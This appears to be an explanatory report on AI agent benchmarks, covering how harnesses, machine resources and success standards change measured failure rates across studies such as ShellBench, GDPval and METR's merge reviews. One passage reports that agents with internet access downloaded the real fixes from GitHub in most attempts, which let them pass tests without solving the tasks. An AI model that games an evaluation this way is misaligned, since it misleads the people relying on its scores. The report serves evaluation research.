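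An attempt can also fail because its history grows too long. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness, never shortens the history. On a set of 45 harder tasks, 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's attempts in this harness ended this way. Most of these were on tasks the model also failed in the other two harnesses, so better handling of the history would probably have saved only a few.

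Harnesses also differ in how their failed attempts end. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) compared three open-source harnesses, with 100 attempts in each. By their classification, Goose never submitted a plausible but wrong solution, while OpenHands-SDK did so 14 times. OpenCode ran out of time most often, 15 times. Vats and Golev regard these patterns as properties of the harness because they recurred with both models tested, although the match was imperfect. Goose hit its 40-turn limit eight times with one model and once with the other.

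Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs of three benchmarks for obstacles such as a crashing browser, a missing file or a software package that would not load. The agent had met at least one in roughly 40 per cent of failed tasks. An agent can meet an obstacle and fail for another reason, so the obstacles probably caused a smaller share of the failures.

### Connecting a harness to a test

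The largest harness effect in these studies comes from the format in which the agent submits its work. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 350 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub, in eight programming languages. The agent has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. The researchers connected the OpenClaw harness to the benchmark in two ways, both times with the model GLM 5.1.

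With a minimal adapter, GLM 5.1 had to write its changes as a patch, a list of altered lines in an exact format. A wrong line number or a missing final line break makes a patch unusable, and 69.1 per cent of attempts failed because of such errors. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the test software produced the patch, which cut unusable patches to under 1.5 per cent. The success rate, averaged over three runs, rose from 19.3 to 71.2 per cent, so the failure rate fell from about 81 to 29 per cent with no change in the model. The higher failure rate mostly measured whether the model could write a patch by hand. An earlier version of the study, which Liu and Han quote, gave success rates of 19.1 and 73.4 per cent.

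Zheng and colleagues then used full adapters to connect seven harnesses and ran each with three models, again three times. The gaps were smaller but still large. These gaps and all score differences below are in percentage points.

| Model | Best harness | Worst harness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-flash | Hermes Agent, 62.8% | GenericAgent, 38.5% | 24.3 points |
| GLM 5.1 | Hermes Agent, 73.1% | GenericAgent, 62.9% | 10.2 points |
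| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Hermes Agent, 81.7% | GenericAgent, 71.5% | 10.2 points |

The same two harnesses came first and last each time, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. GenericAgent was also the cheapest, so some users might reasonably prefer it. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it cost $12 for all 350 tasks, compared with $36 for Hermes Agent.

### Nineteen models in five harnesses

A much larger comparison is *ShellBench*, by Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), some of whom help maintain OpenClaw, one of the harnesses they tested. It has 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, and an attempt passes only if it meets every correctness and safety requirement. The December 2026 version covers 19 models and five harnesses: Pi, Hermes, OpenClaw, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The researchers left out one of the 95 possible pairs of model and harness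 for technical reasons. They ran the other 94 on every task, with three attempts at each of three settings for how much the model reasons, for a total of 84,600 attempts.

The median gap between the best and worst models with the same harness was 47.9 points. The median gap between the best and worst harnesses with the same model was 8.3 points. Someone choosing from the whole list would therefore gain far more from the right model than from the right harness.

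Among the five models with the highest averages, however, the median spread was 7.9 points across models and 9.6 across harnesses. The table gives these models' success rates in per cent.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Hermes | OpenClaw | Pi | Average | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.4 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.3 | 62.5 | 9.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 63.0 | 60.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 61.9 | 5.3 |
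| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2 | 63.6 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 61.4 | 11.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 56.6 | 56.8 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 60.6 | 58.8 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.1 | 63.7 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.6 | 58.7 | 9.6 |

GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in the Pi harness but loses to it by 7.6 points in Claude Code. A publisher who used only one of these harnesses could have named either model the better one, depending on the harness, even with accurate figures and identical tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol ranks first of the five models in OpenClaw and last in Claude Code.

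Koc and colleagues caution against drawing a general rule from the top five models. They picked those models by their scores, so the scores were bound to be close, while the harness scores were free to vary. The comparison does show that the choice of harness can determine how leading models rank against each other, which is usually what leaderboard readers care about.

The low scores of two OpenAI models in Claude Code may reflect a poor fit between those models and that harness. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of robot tasks, reports a similar result. GPT-6 Astra solved 34 per cent of 456 tests in Codex and 22 per cent in Claude Code, although it had only one attempt at each test.

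Gemini 4 Carbon's low scores seem to have a different cause. In Pi and Claude Code, about 13 per cent of its attempts failed every check, compared with at most 1.3 per cent in the other three harnesses. Koc and colleagues treat failing every check as a sign that an attempt produced no work. Leaving those attempts out would raise Gemini's score to about 63 per cent in Pi and 62 in Claude Code, close to its results elsewhere. Most of its 9.6-point spread may therefore come from attempts that produced no work. The published data can't show whether the model, the harness or the connection to Google's servers caused these failures.

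### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard at Princeton University runs many models under the same conditions to make their results comparable. For the 2025 study, Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They used one or two harnesses per benchmark and kept these the same across models.

Even in this study, some models worked better with particular harnesses. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark also tended to beat the team's general-purpose one. On a small version of SWE-bench, the specialised harness won 11 of 12 comparisons.

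The biggest surprise came from CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which an agent receives the code behind a scientific paper and has to get it running and reproduce the results. The leaderboard's standard harness was CORE-Agent. An outside researcher tried Claude Code instead, and in December 2025 the team published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The table shows the success rates from that post and from the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, before any correction of grading errors.

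| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Claude Opus 4.5 failed 58 per cent of the 45 tasks in CORE-Agent, where it scored lower than the older Opus 4.1. It failed 22 per cent of the same tasks in Claude Code. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists a success rate of 33 per cent in the general-purpose harness, which is a failure rate of 67 per cent. The failure rate in Claude Code fell to about 5 per cent after the team also corrected the grading.

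These are single runs. The nine-point drop for Opus 4.1 is a difference of four tasks, which could easily be chance, but the gain for Opus 4.5 is 16 tasks. The team was unsure of the reason, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may get in the way of stronger ones.

### Why studies disagree about the size of the effect

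Vats and Golev found much smaller effects when they ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. The success rates differed by 2 percentage points for one model and 8 for the other. The harnesses differed far more in their use of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for. The OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose harness, though part of that ratio may arise because the harnesses count tokens differently.

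Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and found that no harness was best overall. Unlike most researchers, they also repeated runs with nothing changed. On their 45 harder tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks at the median. Running the same harness again also changed 13 per cent, while switching the model changed 26 per cent.

The table lists the main comparisons. The last column shows how much the same model's success rate differed between its best and worst harness.

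| Study | Models and harnesses | Tasks | Runs of each pair | Gap for one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 and 7 | 350 | 3 | 10 to 24 points |
| Koc and colleagues | 18 and 5 | 100 | 9 | 4 to 18 points |
| *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* | 4 and 2 | 45 | 1 | 9 to 36 points |
| Vats and Golev | 2 and 3 | 50 | 1 | 2 to 8 points |
| Liu and Han, larger task set | 4 and 3 | 391 to 445 | 1 or 2 | 2 to 9 points |

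Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers report results. Zheng and colleagues highlight the largest gap, 24.3 points, while Koc and colleagues highlight a median. The number of harnesses also matters, because a larger set is more likely to include a very good or very bad one. If harness effects followed a bell curve, the expected gap between best and worst would be about 1.7 standard deviations among three harnesses, 2.3 among five and 2.7 among seven. ShellBench's two spreads need the same adjustment, since one covers 18 models and the other five harnesses. Even if models and harnesses varied equally, the spread among 18 models would be about 1.6 times the spread among five harnesses. After adjusting for this, models varied nearly four times as much as harnesses, compared with about six times based on the raw spreads of 47.9 and 8.3.

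Results also differ by chance, especially in small studies. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of 5 points four times in five. The 8-point gap in Vats and Golev's study comes from one run of 50 tasks, so it could be a real effect or chance.

The studies also count different things as harnesses. Liu and Han compared finished products that people use for programming, all properly connected to the test. Zheng and colleagues included general-purpose assistants not designed mainly for fixing software, as well as one built to save tokens. A harness that is badly connected or poorly suited to the task can lower a model's score by dozens of points, whereas the differences between good ones tend to be small.

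Even good harnesses can get very different results with a particular model or set of tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on Liu and Han's harder tasks and by less than 2 points on the larger set. A gap measured with one model on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about other combinations of model and benchmark.

### Memory, time and money

The computer an agent runs on can also determine whether it passes. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, didn't match the official leaderboard. Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of processor capacity and memory. Anthropic's system shut down any task that exceeded this amount, even for a moment, while the leaderboard's system was more lenient.

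The engineers then tested six settings, from the strict limit to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 per cent of attempts under the strict limit to 2.1 per cent with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5 per cent with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strict limit.

Fewer crashes explain only part of this. The success rate barely changed as resources rose to three times the recommended level, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4, so at least 2 points of the rise must have come from attempts that would not have crashed at the lower setting. More memory let agents use methods that had not been possible before, such as installing large software packages.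 In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a set of data-science tools, which exhausts the memory under a tight limit. Others write the mathematics themselves and need very little. A strict limit therefore favours models that use little memory over those that rely on heavy tools, which benefit from a generous one.

The effect of machine resources depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the success rate by only 1.54 percentage points, because those tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 percentage points unless the publisher has documented and matched the set-up. That threshold is a sensible minimum, though it accounts only for differences in the machine, not the harness.

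Some faults in the environment make agents look better than they are. When Liu and Han first ran their tests with internet access, agents downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71 per cent of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts. Liu and Han therefore discarded those runs and cut off the connection. Zheng and colleagues found the fixes in the test's files, which included a record of later changes to each project. Removing that record lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8 points and Qwen 3.6-flash's by 2.

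Time limits probably matter less than the number of timeouts suggests. Vats and Golev allowed 15 minutes per task, and about a third of all failures came from running out of time or turns. But an agent still working when time runs out is often stuck. In one of Liu and Han's runs, nine OpenCode attempts reached the time limit. A rerun with a much longer limit removed every timeout and changed the number of passes by one.

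A limit on reasoning can have a larger effect. In ShellBench, GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5 per cent of attempts at its lowest reasoning setting and 66.4 per cent at its highest. It beat every other model at the highest setting but ranked fourth when its three settings were averaged. But more reasoning doesn't always help. Gemini 4 Carbon dropped from 60.4 to 56.3 per cent, and extra reasoning left the score unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

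Spending caps affect some harnesses more than others. Koc and colleagues estimated that GPT-6 Astra cost $0.60 per attempt in Pi and $1.94 in OpenClaw. Dividing by the success rates gives about $0.92 and $3.11 per successful attempt. A cap of $1 per attempt might therefore stop many attempts in OpenClaw that would have finished in Pi. Cost can also keep a model out of a test. Kapoor and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 on Online Mind2Web instead of Opus 4.1 because they expected Opus 4.1 to cost about $20,000.

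### One standard harness or the best one for each model

Before there was a standard harness, models were rarely compared in the same one. Kapoor and colleagues checked their nine benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had run four or more of their models in the same harness. On the other seven, readers couldn't tell whether a higher score came from a better model or from better software around it. A standard harness also stops a company from tuning the software far more thoroughly for its own model than for a rival's.

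The weakness of this argument is its assumption that the same software works equally well for every model. The leaderboard's team had expected to swap models freely within a harness, but began to reconsider after the CORE-Bench result. CORE-Agent was the same for every model, yet it hid most of what Opus 4.5 could do. The standard score would have misled anyone who wanted to know whether AI could reproduce scientific results.

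Testing each model in its best harness avoids this problem and comes closer to what a well-informed customer would get. But finding the best harness means trying several, and picking the highest score inflates the result. Suppose five harnesses are equally good for a model and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the five scores will be, on average, 2.3 points too high. A publisher who tries five harnesses with one model and only one with its rival gives the first model that unearned advantage. Tuning a harness on the test's own tasks can inflate the score further. Zheng and colleagues used an automatic method to improve GenericAgent on the same tasks they later scored, and its result with Qwen 3.6-flash rose from 38.5 to 45.1 per cent. They warn against treating this as a fair comparison.

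A model's best score often comes from a harness other than its developer's own. Of the eight OpenAI and Anthropic models in ShellBench, only two, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored highest in their developer's harness. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared developers' harnesses with Inspect, a general-purpose one, on 570 cases. DeepSeek's model scored 4.4 points higher in its developer's harness than in Inspect, while the GLM model scored 6.8 points lower.

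The right choice of harness depends on what the figure is supposed to show. A company about to buy an agent should look at results for the exact model and harness it would use. Someone asking whether AI can do a task at all, for example to judge a danger, needs results from the best harness available, because a poor one would give false reassurance. A claim that one model is better than another needs results from several harnesses.

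Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, work out why more tasks can't replace more harnesses. They define reliability as the share of the variation in measured scores that reflects lasting differences between models. With a very large number of tasks on one benchmark, it approaches

reliability = M / (M + P ÷ n)

where M is the variance between models, P is the variance from particular models suiting particular harnesses, and n is the number of harnesses. If M and P are equal, one harness gives a reliability of 0.50, two give 0.67 and five give 0.83, however many tasks the test has.

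Hardy and colleagues applied a fuller version of this formula to the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Rankings of model and harness pairs were very reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99, but the reliability of rankings of models alone ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. On Online Mind2Web, the benchmark where Claude and OpenAI models suited different harnesses, adding an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings only from 0.148 to 0.153.

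On ShellBench, for example, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points when both run in the Pi harness, but by 0.6 points when results are averaged over five harnesses. With each model in its best harness, they tie at 65.3 per cent.

Running every model in five harnesses costs roughly five times as much as running it in one, which is probably why few publishers do it. Using fewer tasks could offset some of that cost. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a smaller, balanced selection from the leaderboard's nine benchmarks would rank models about as reliably as the full set, for about $19,000 instead of more than $47,000.

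## What counts as success

When an attempt ends, the agent leaves behind a piece of work, and the test's designers must have decided how good that work has to be. Four standards are common:

- Under a partial score, the work earns credit for the share of the task's requirements that it meets.
- For a full pass, the work must meet every requirement on a list that the designers wrote in advance.
- To be as good as a professional's work, it must at least tie when an expert compares it with what a professional made for the same task.
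- To be acceptable, it must be something that the client, or the maintainer of a software project, would take as it stands.

Suppose a café owner asks an agent for a concert poster with the date, address, price and starting time. If the agent's poster has all four, it is a full pass. It loses the comparison with a good designer's poster if the designer's is more attractive, but the owner may be happy to print it anyway. If the agent leaves out the price, the poster gets a partial score of 75 per cent, and the owner might still accept it and write the price in by hand. A poster with all four details in an unreadable typeface would be a full pass, but no owner would accept it. Acceptance can therefore be easier or harder to achieve than a full pass, depending on how well the written list of requirements captures what the client wants.

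Graders also make mistakes, but the standards would give different results even if every verdict were correct.

### One dinner, 846 attempts

One of the 100 everyday tasks in ShellBench shows how far apart the results can be. The user asks the agent where Zainab should have dinner with three friends that evening. The agent has to write a short note that recommends one restaurant, rules out the near-misses and names "the exact files you used for the decisive budget/timing call".

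The information is spread over 180 files. One friend can't eat shellfish, including shrimp paste, and another can't eat sesame. Zainab leaves work at 6.20 and must be back online by 8.45, and the group wants to spend about as much as usual. A saved web page lists Marlowe Bistro as open, but a newer email from the restaurant announces a private party. Baan Thai's Battersea branch has a free table but is further away, and the Bloomsbury branch can't promise a curry without shrimp paste. The right answer is Kesar Kitchen in Clerkenwell, where the group already has a booking that mentions both allergies.

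The grader checks nine criteria, four for correctness and five for safety. In the December 2026 version of the study, Koc and colleagues report 846 attempts at this task, nine for each pair of model and harness.

| Standard | Attempts that meet it | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right restaurant | 828 | 97.9% | 2.1% |
| Met every criterion, leaving aside the naming of sources | 738 | 87.2% | 12.8% |
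| Met all nine criteria | 220 | 26.0% | 74.0% |

The large drop comes from 518 attempts that met eight of the nine criteria and failed only because the note did not name its sources properly. With equal weight on every criterion, the average partial score is at least 80 per cent, even if the 108 attempts with other faults scored zero.

There is a good case for calling the 518 attempts failures. The user asked for the file names, so a note without them is incomplete. The names also matter because the files include an outdated web page that looks as credible as the email that contradicts it. A reader who knows which files the agent relied on can check the recommendation in a minute. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, calls the standard demanding, "and deliberately so", arguing that in work such as reconciling payments, one missing requirement can decide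 whether the result is ready to use.

The argument for counting the 518 notes as successes is that the user needed somewhere to eat. Every note gave a restaurant that suited the allergies, the budget and the timetable, and the user could get the missing file names with one more message. A stronger objection is that the grader's rule is stricter than the request. The user asked for the files the agent had used. To pass, the note must name five particular records or their equivalents: the group chat, Zainab's travel calendar, the receipts from earlier dinners, the booking confirmation and the list of vouchers. An agent that chose a restaurant using only three of them, and named those three, would have done what the user asked and still failed. In one recorded attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 left out two of the required sources. Koc and colleagues point out that the counts don't show which records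 an agent read, so they can't show how many of the 518 notes listed every file the agent used but fewer than the grader required.

On balance, 26 per cent is a fair figure for how often agents followed this request as its designers understood it. It is a poor guide to how often an agent would send four people to the wrong restaurant, which happened 18 times in 846.

The same question affects the whole benchmark, because 77 of the 100 tasks have at least one criterion about naming sources. Safety criteria also lower the overall pass rate, from 48.3 per cent of attempts when only correctness criteria count to 42.9 per cent when both do. An answer can fail some safety criteria by leaving something out. In another task, 646 of 846 attempts failed a safety criterion about a child's school pickup, which an answer could fail by not mentioning the pickup. Koc and colleagues warn against reading this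 as a count of children left waiting.

### Two tests of paid work

In autumn 2025, two tests of paid work produced very different results for the same generation of models. On OpenAI's GDPval, the best model did at least as well as an experienced professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects.

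*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a finished product for comparison, such as a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Experts in the same occupation graded the 220 public tasks by ranking the model's work and the professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model had three attempts at each task, and three experts judged each attempt.

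Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Remote Labor Index* from 240 finished jobs, including product designs, animations, floor plans and music. They bought samples of past work from freelancers on the platform Upwork and added some projects from elsewhere. The agent gets the client's brief and the input files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's, and the majority decides whether the agent succeeded.

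The Remote Labor Index tests both whether a client would accept the work and how it compares with a freelancer's, though people often describe it as a test of acceptance alone. Evaluators use a three-point scale. Work gets the lowest rating if it satisfies the brief less well than the freelancer's, or is of much lower quality, so that a reasonable client would not accept it. It gets the middle rating if it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and a client would accept it, and the highest if it is also better overall. The scale has no rating for an animation that is slightly worse than the freelancer's but good enough to pay for.

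| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, of which 220 public | 240, of which 10 public |
| Typical result | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average time for a professional | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Standard | At least as good as the professional's | At least as good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
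| Best at launch | Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6% | Manus, 2.5% |
| Latest best | GPT-5.2 Pro, 74% (February 2026) | Claude Fable 5, 15.8% (July 2026) |

The 74 per cent, made up of 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties, comes from Brand and Burnham (2026), *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a comparison published by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50 per cent of the time and tied 21 per cent, so its success rate was 71 per cent if ties count and 50 per cent if they don't. Newer models have since attempted the same tasks, including GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis (2026) tested in September. But as Brand and Burnham explain, that company's version uses an AI model to compare the models' work with each other, so it doesn't give a success rate against professionals.

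The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Remote Labor Index scores of 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 for GPT-5.5. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard has the same results. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported the best score as 16.1 per cent in July. The rise from 2.5 per cent at launch reflects changes in the test setup as well as better models. At launch, agents had a budget of $30 per project. By July they had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised each draft and sent it back for revision.

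### How much of the gap comes from the standard

GDPval includes an experiment that judges the same work by a different standard. Patwardhan and colleagues took cases in which GPT-5 had lost to the professional and asked other experts how bad the model's work was. About 29 per cent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The catastrophic ones, about 3 per cent of all ratings, were for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In another 23 per cent, the new expert preferred the model's work. The remaining 48 per cent or so were "acceptable but subpar", meaning the work was usable but the professional's was better.

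GPT-5's win rate was 39.0 per cent. If the other 61 per cent were all losses of this kind, and 29 per cent of those were unfit for use, then about 18 per cent of its work was unfit for use (0.61 × 0.29). The same work therefore has a failure rate of 61 per cent if success means beating a professional, and about 18 per cent if it means producing something usable. The lower figure assumes that the work that beat a professional's was usable, which isn't certain, because the professional's version may have been poor too.

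The choice also matters for estimates of time saved. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R the time to review its work, w the chance that the work is good enough, and H the time the professional needs to do the task alone. On average H is 404 minutes and R is 109, and GPT-5 needs less than five minutes. With w at 39 per cent, the expected time is about 360 minutes, so the professional finishes 1.12 times as fast. If usable work is enough, w rises to about 82 per cent and the expected time drops to about 185 minutes, or 2.2 times as fast. Neither calculation includes the cost of a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

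Changing the standard can thus move GDPval's result by about 40 points, but differences in standards explain little of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. In both, work succeeds if it is at least as good as a professional's. The extra condition about the client adds almost nothing, since the freelancers' versions were already acceptable and anything as good would be too.

The tasks are the more likely explanation. Brand and Burnham note that evaluators had to judge each project's result by looking or listening, which tilted the Remote Labor Index towards multimedia work, where models are generally weaker than with text. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 71 per cent of GDPval comparisons and, at a lower reasoning setting, on 2.5 per cent of Remote Labor Index projects. Project length seems to matter less than one would expect. In the July results, success rates on the Remote Labor Index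 stayed flat or rose slightly as the work took humans longer, whereas on GDPval they fell.

The set-up also held agents back. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first round had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, and programs such as Photoshop would not run on the Linux desktop.

Much of the rejected work would have failed under a more lenient standard too. Mazeika and colleagues found that 35.7 per cent of the agents' work was incomplete and 17.6 per cent had corrupted or unusable files, with some overlap. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Poor quality, the most common fault at 45.6 per cent, is more open to dispute. It covers childlike drawings that no client would pay for, but also web games that worked and merely looked unprofessional. Rating the rejected projects again with a category for usable but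 inferior work would show how much the combined scale lowers the score.

Press coverage of the Remote Labor Index mostly left out the standard for success. *Beyond the Hype*, an article from the United Nations University (UNU), reported that AI agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks". The best agent fell short of the freelancer on 97.5 per cent of the projects. UNU also wrote that the 2.5 per cent was for "the easy stuff", because the researchers had left out work that needs live contact with people. But the researchers also left out back-end programming, which was hard to show on their evaluation website and which agents tend to do comparatively well, so not all the exclusions made the test easier.

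Success rates can be measured by the number of projects completed or by their value. Manus completed 2.5 per cent of projects, but these were mostly cheap ones, worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, so its success rate by value was 1.2 per cent.

### Code that passes and code that gets merged

In open-source software, a change counts as accepted when a maintainer reviews it and decides to merge it into the project. Most programming benchmarks skip this review and run automated tests, which check whether the code behaves correctly.

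In August 2025 METR compared the two standards on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a simple harness, passed the tests written by the original human programmers 38 per cent of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of the model's changes in full. None was ready to merge, including the four that had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. One also had a fault in its core functionality that the tests had missed.

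The failure rate was 62 per cent by the tests and 100 per cent on review, but the work still had value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a change that had passed the tests, while the original programmers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the jobs from scratch. These are rough estimates by people who didn't work on the projects. Both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and tests, and a small team writing software for its own use might have merged some of the changes as they were.

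This study's obvious weakness was that no maintainer took part. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing who or what had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. METR mixed in 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of those.

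METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so an agent with 34 per cent of its work accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. On average, the acceptance rate was 35 percentage points lower than the test pass rate before this adjustment and 24 points lower after it. With these average gaps, if an agent passes the tests on 60 per cent of jobs, maintainers would merge its work on about 25 per cent, or about 36 per cent after the adjustment. Its failure rate is then 40 per cent by the tests, about 75 per cent by unadjusted acceptance, and about 64 per cent by adjusted acceptance.

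Dividing by 0.68 is right only if maintainers are equally likely to reject a good change whether an agent or a person wrote it. They may have recognised some of the human changes, which were already part of their projects. That would have raised the human acceptance rate and made the agents look worse. But METR helped the agents by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault it had found in every passing change the year before.

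The agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human programmer normally would. METR therefore doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Better instructions or a round of feedback might have fixed many of the problems with style and project conventions.

The two standards can also show different rates of progress. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, test results clearly improved, but the share of work that maintainers would merge hardly rose. On many jobs where the older model failed the tests, the newer one passed them but failed on code quality. Over the whole period, acceptance rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test results. METR regards this as weak evidence because the difference was no longer statistically significant when it included only the leading model at each point.

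Asking maintainers to review every attempt is slow and expensive, so FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, has them write down their standards in advance. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The criteria cover correctness, test quality, style, and whether the agent kept to its assigned task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the next version, in which the grader combines hidden tests with a list of requirements written by the maintainer.

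This makes acceptance something like a full pass again, but on a list that comes from the person who would have to accept the work. Maintainers can't foresee every reason they might have for rejecting a change, so the list may let through some work they would turn down in person. It may also rule out a change they would have merged anyway.

On 27 October 2026 Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, which again tests whether a maintainer would merge the change. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in its comparison. Cognition's tasks are different from and harder than those in older benchmarks, so subtracting this score from an older benchmark's test score wouldn't give the current gap between passing and merging. The score does show that the best public models still miss this standard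 on about half of a difficult set of jobs, and that the 2025 result of zero out of 15 is out of date as a measure of what agents can do.

### When a human success rate is needed

Without the 47 human changes, METR's readers would have compared the agents with an imaginary programmer whose work always gets merged. A human success rate is needed whenever someone uses a failure rate to claim that agents are worse than people, or not yet good enough to do a person's job. It is also needed when the standard is strict or unusual, because people might often fail it too. The dinner task's reference answer passes all nine criteria, so a pass is possible, but a friend writing to Zainab would probably not name five files and so might fail.

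Two other uses of a failure rate don't require a human baseline. Someone comparing two models on the same test needs only their scores. Someone deciding whether to let an agent make payments unsupervised has to start with how much a mistake would cost, although it would help to know how often the current staff make the same mistake.

| Test | What it tells about people on the same tasks |
|---|---|
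| TheAgentCompany | People completed every task while building the test, with no record of how often they succeeded at the first try |
| GDPval | One professional's work for each task, as the standard of comparison |
| Remote Labor Index | One freelancer's work for each project, as the standard of comparison |
| METR's study of August 2025 | The human programmer's change for each job, as a reference |
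| METR's maintainer reviews | Maintainers accepted 68% of 47 human changes |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index appear to have a human success rate of 100 per cent, but only because the human work defines success. A second professional would not reach it. Suppose two equally good professionals do the same task and experts call it a tie with probability t. Each of them wins half of the remaining comparisons, so the chance that one does at least as well as the other is

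(1 − t) ÷ 2 + t = (1 + t) ÷ 2

If 14 per cent of comparisons on GDPval are ties, as they were for GPT-5.2 Pro, an equally good professional would win or tie 57 per cent of the time and "fail" the other 43 per cent. GPT-5.2 Pro failed only 26 per cent of the time, so the experts preferred its work to the professional's more often than the reverse. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6 per cent of the time, which is below parity whatever its tie rate, because an equally good professional would win or tie at least half the time.

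The same reasoning applies to the Remote Labor Index, where a second freelancer given the same brief would also lose some comparisons. The freelancers chose which past projects to offer, and the researchers kept fewer than half of the 550 they collected, partly on grounds of quality, so the agents were compared with work that had been selected twice. A score of 2.5 per cent is poor even allowing for this, but these effects will matter more as scores rise, because a competent second freelancer's score is unknown and almost certainly below 100 per cent.

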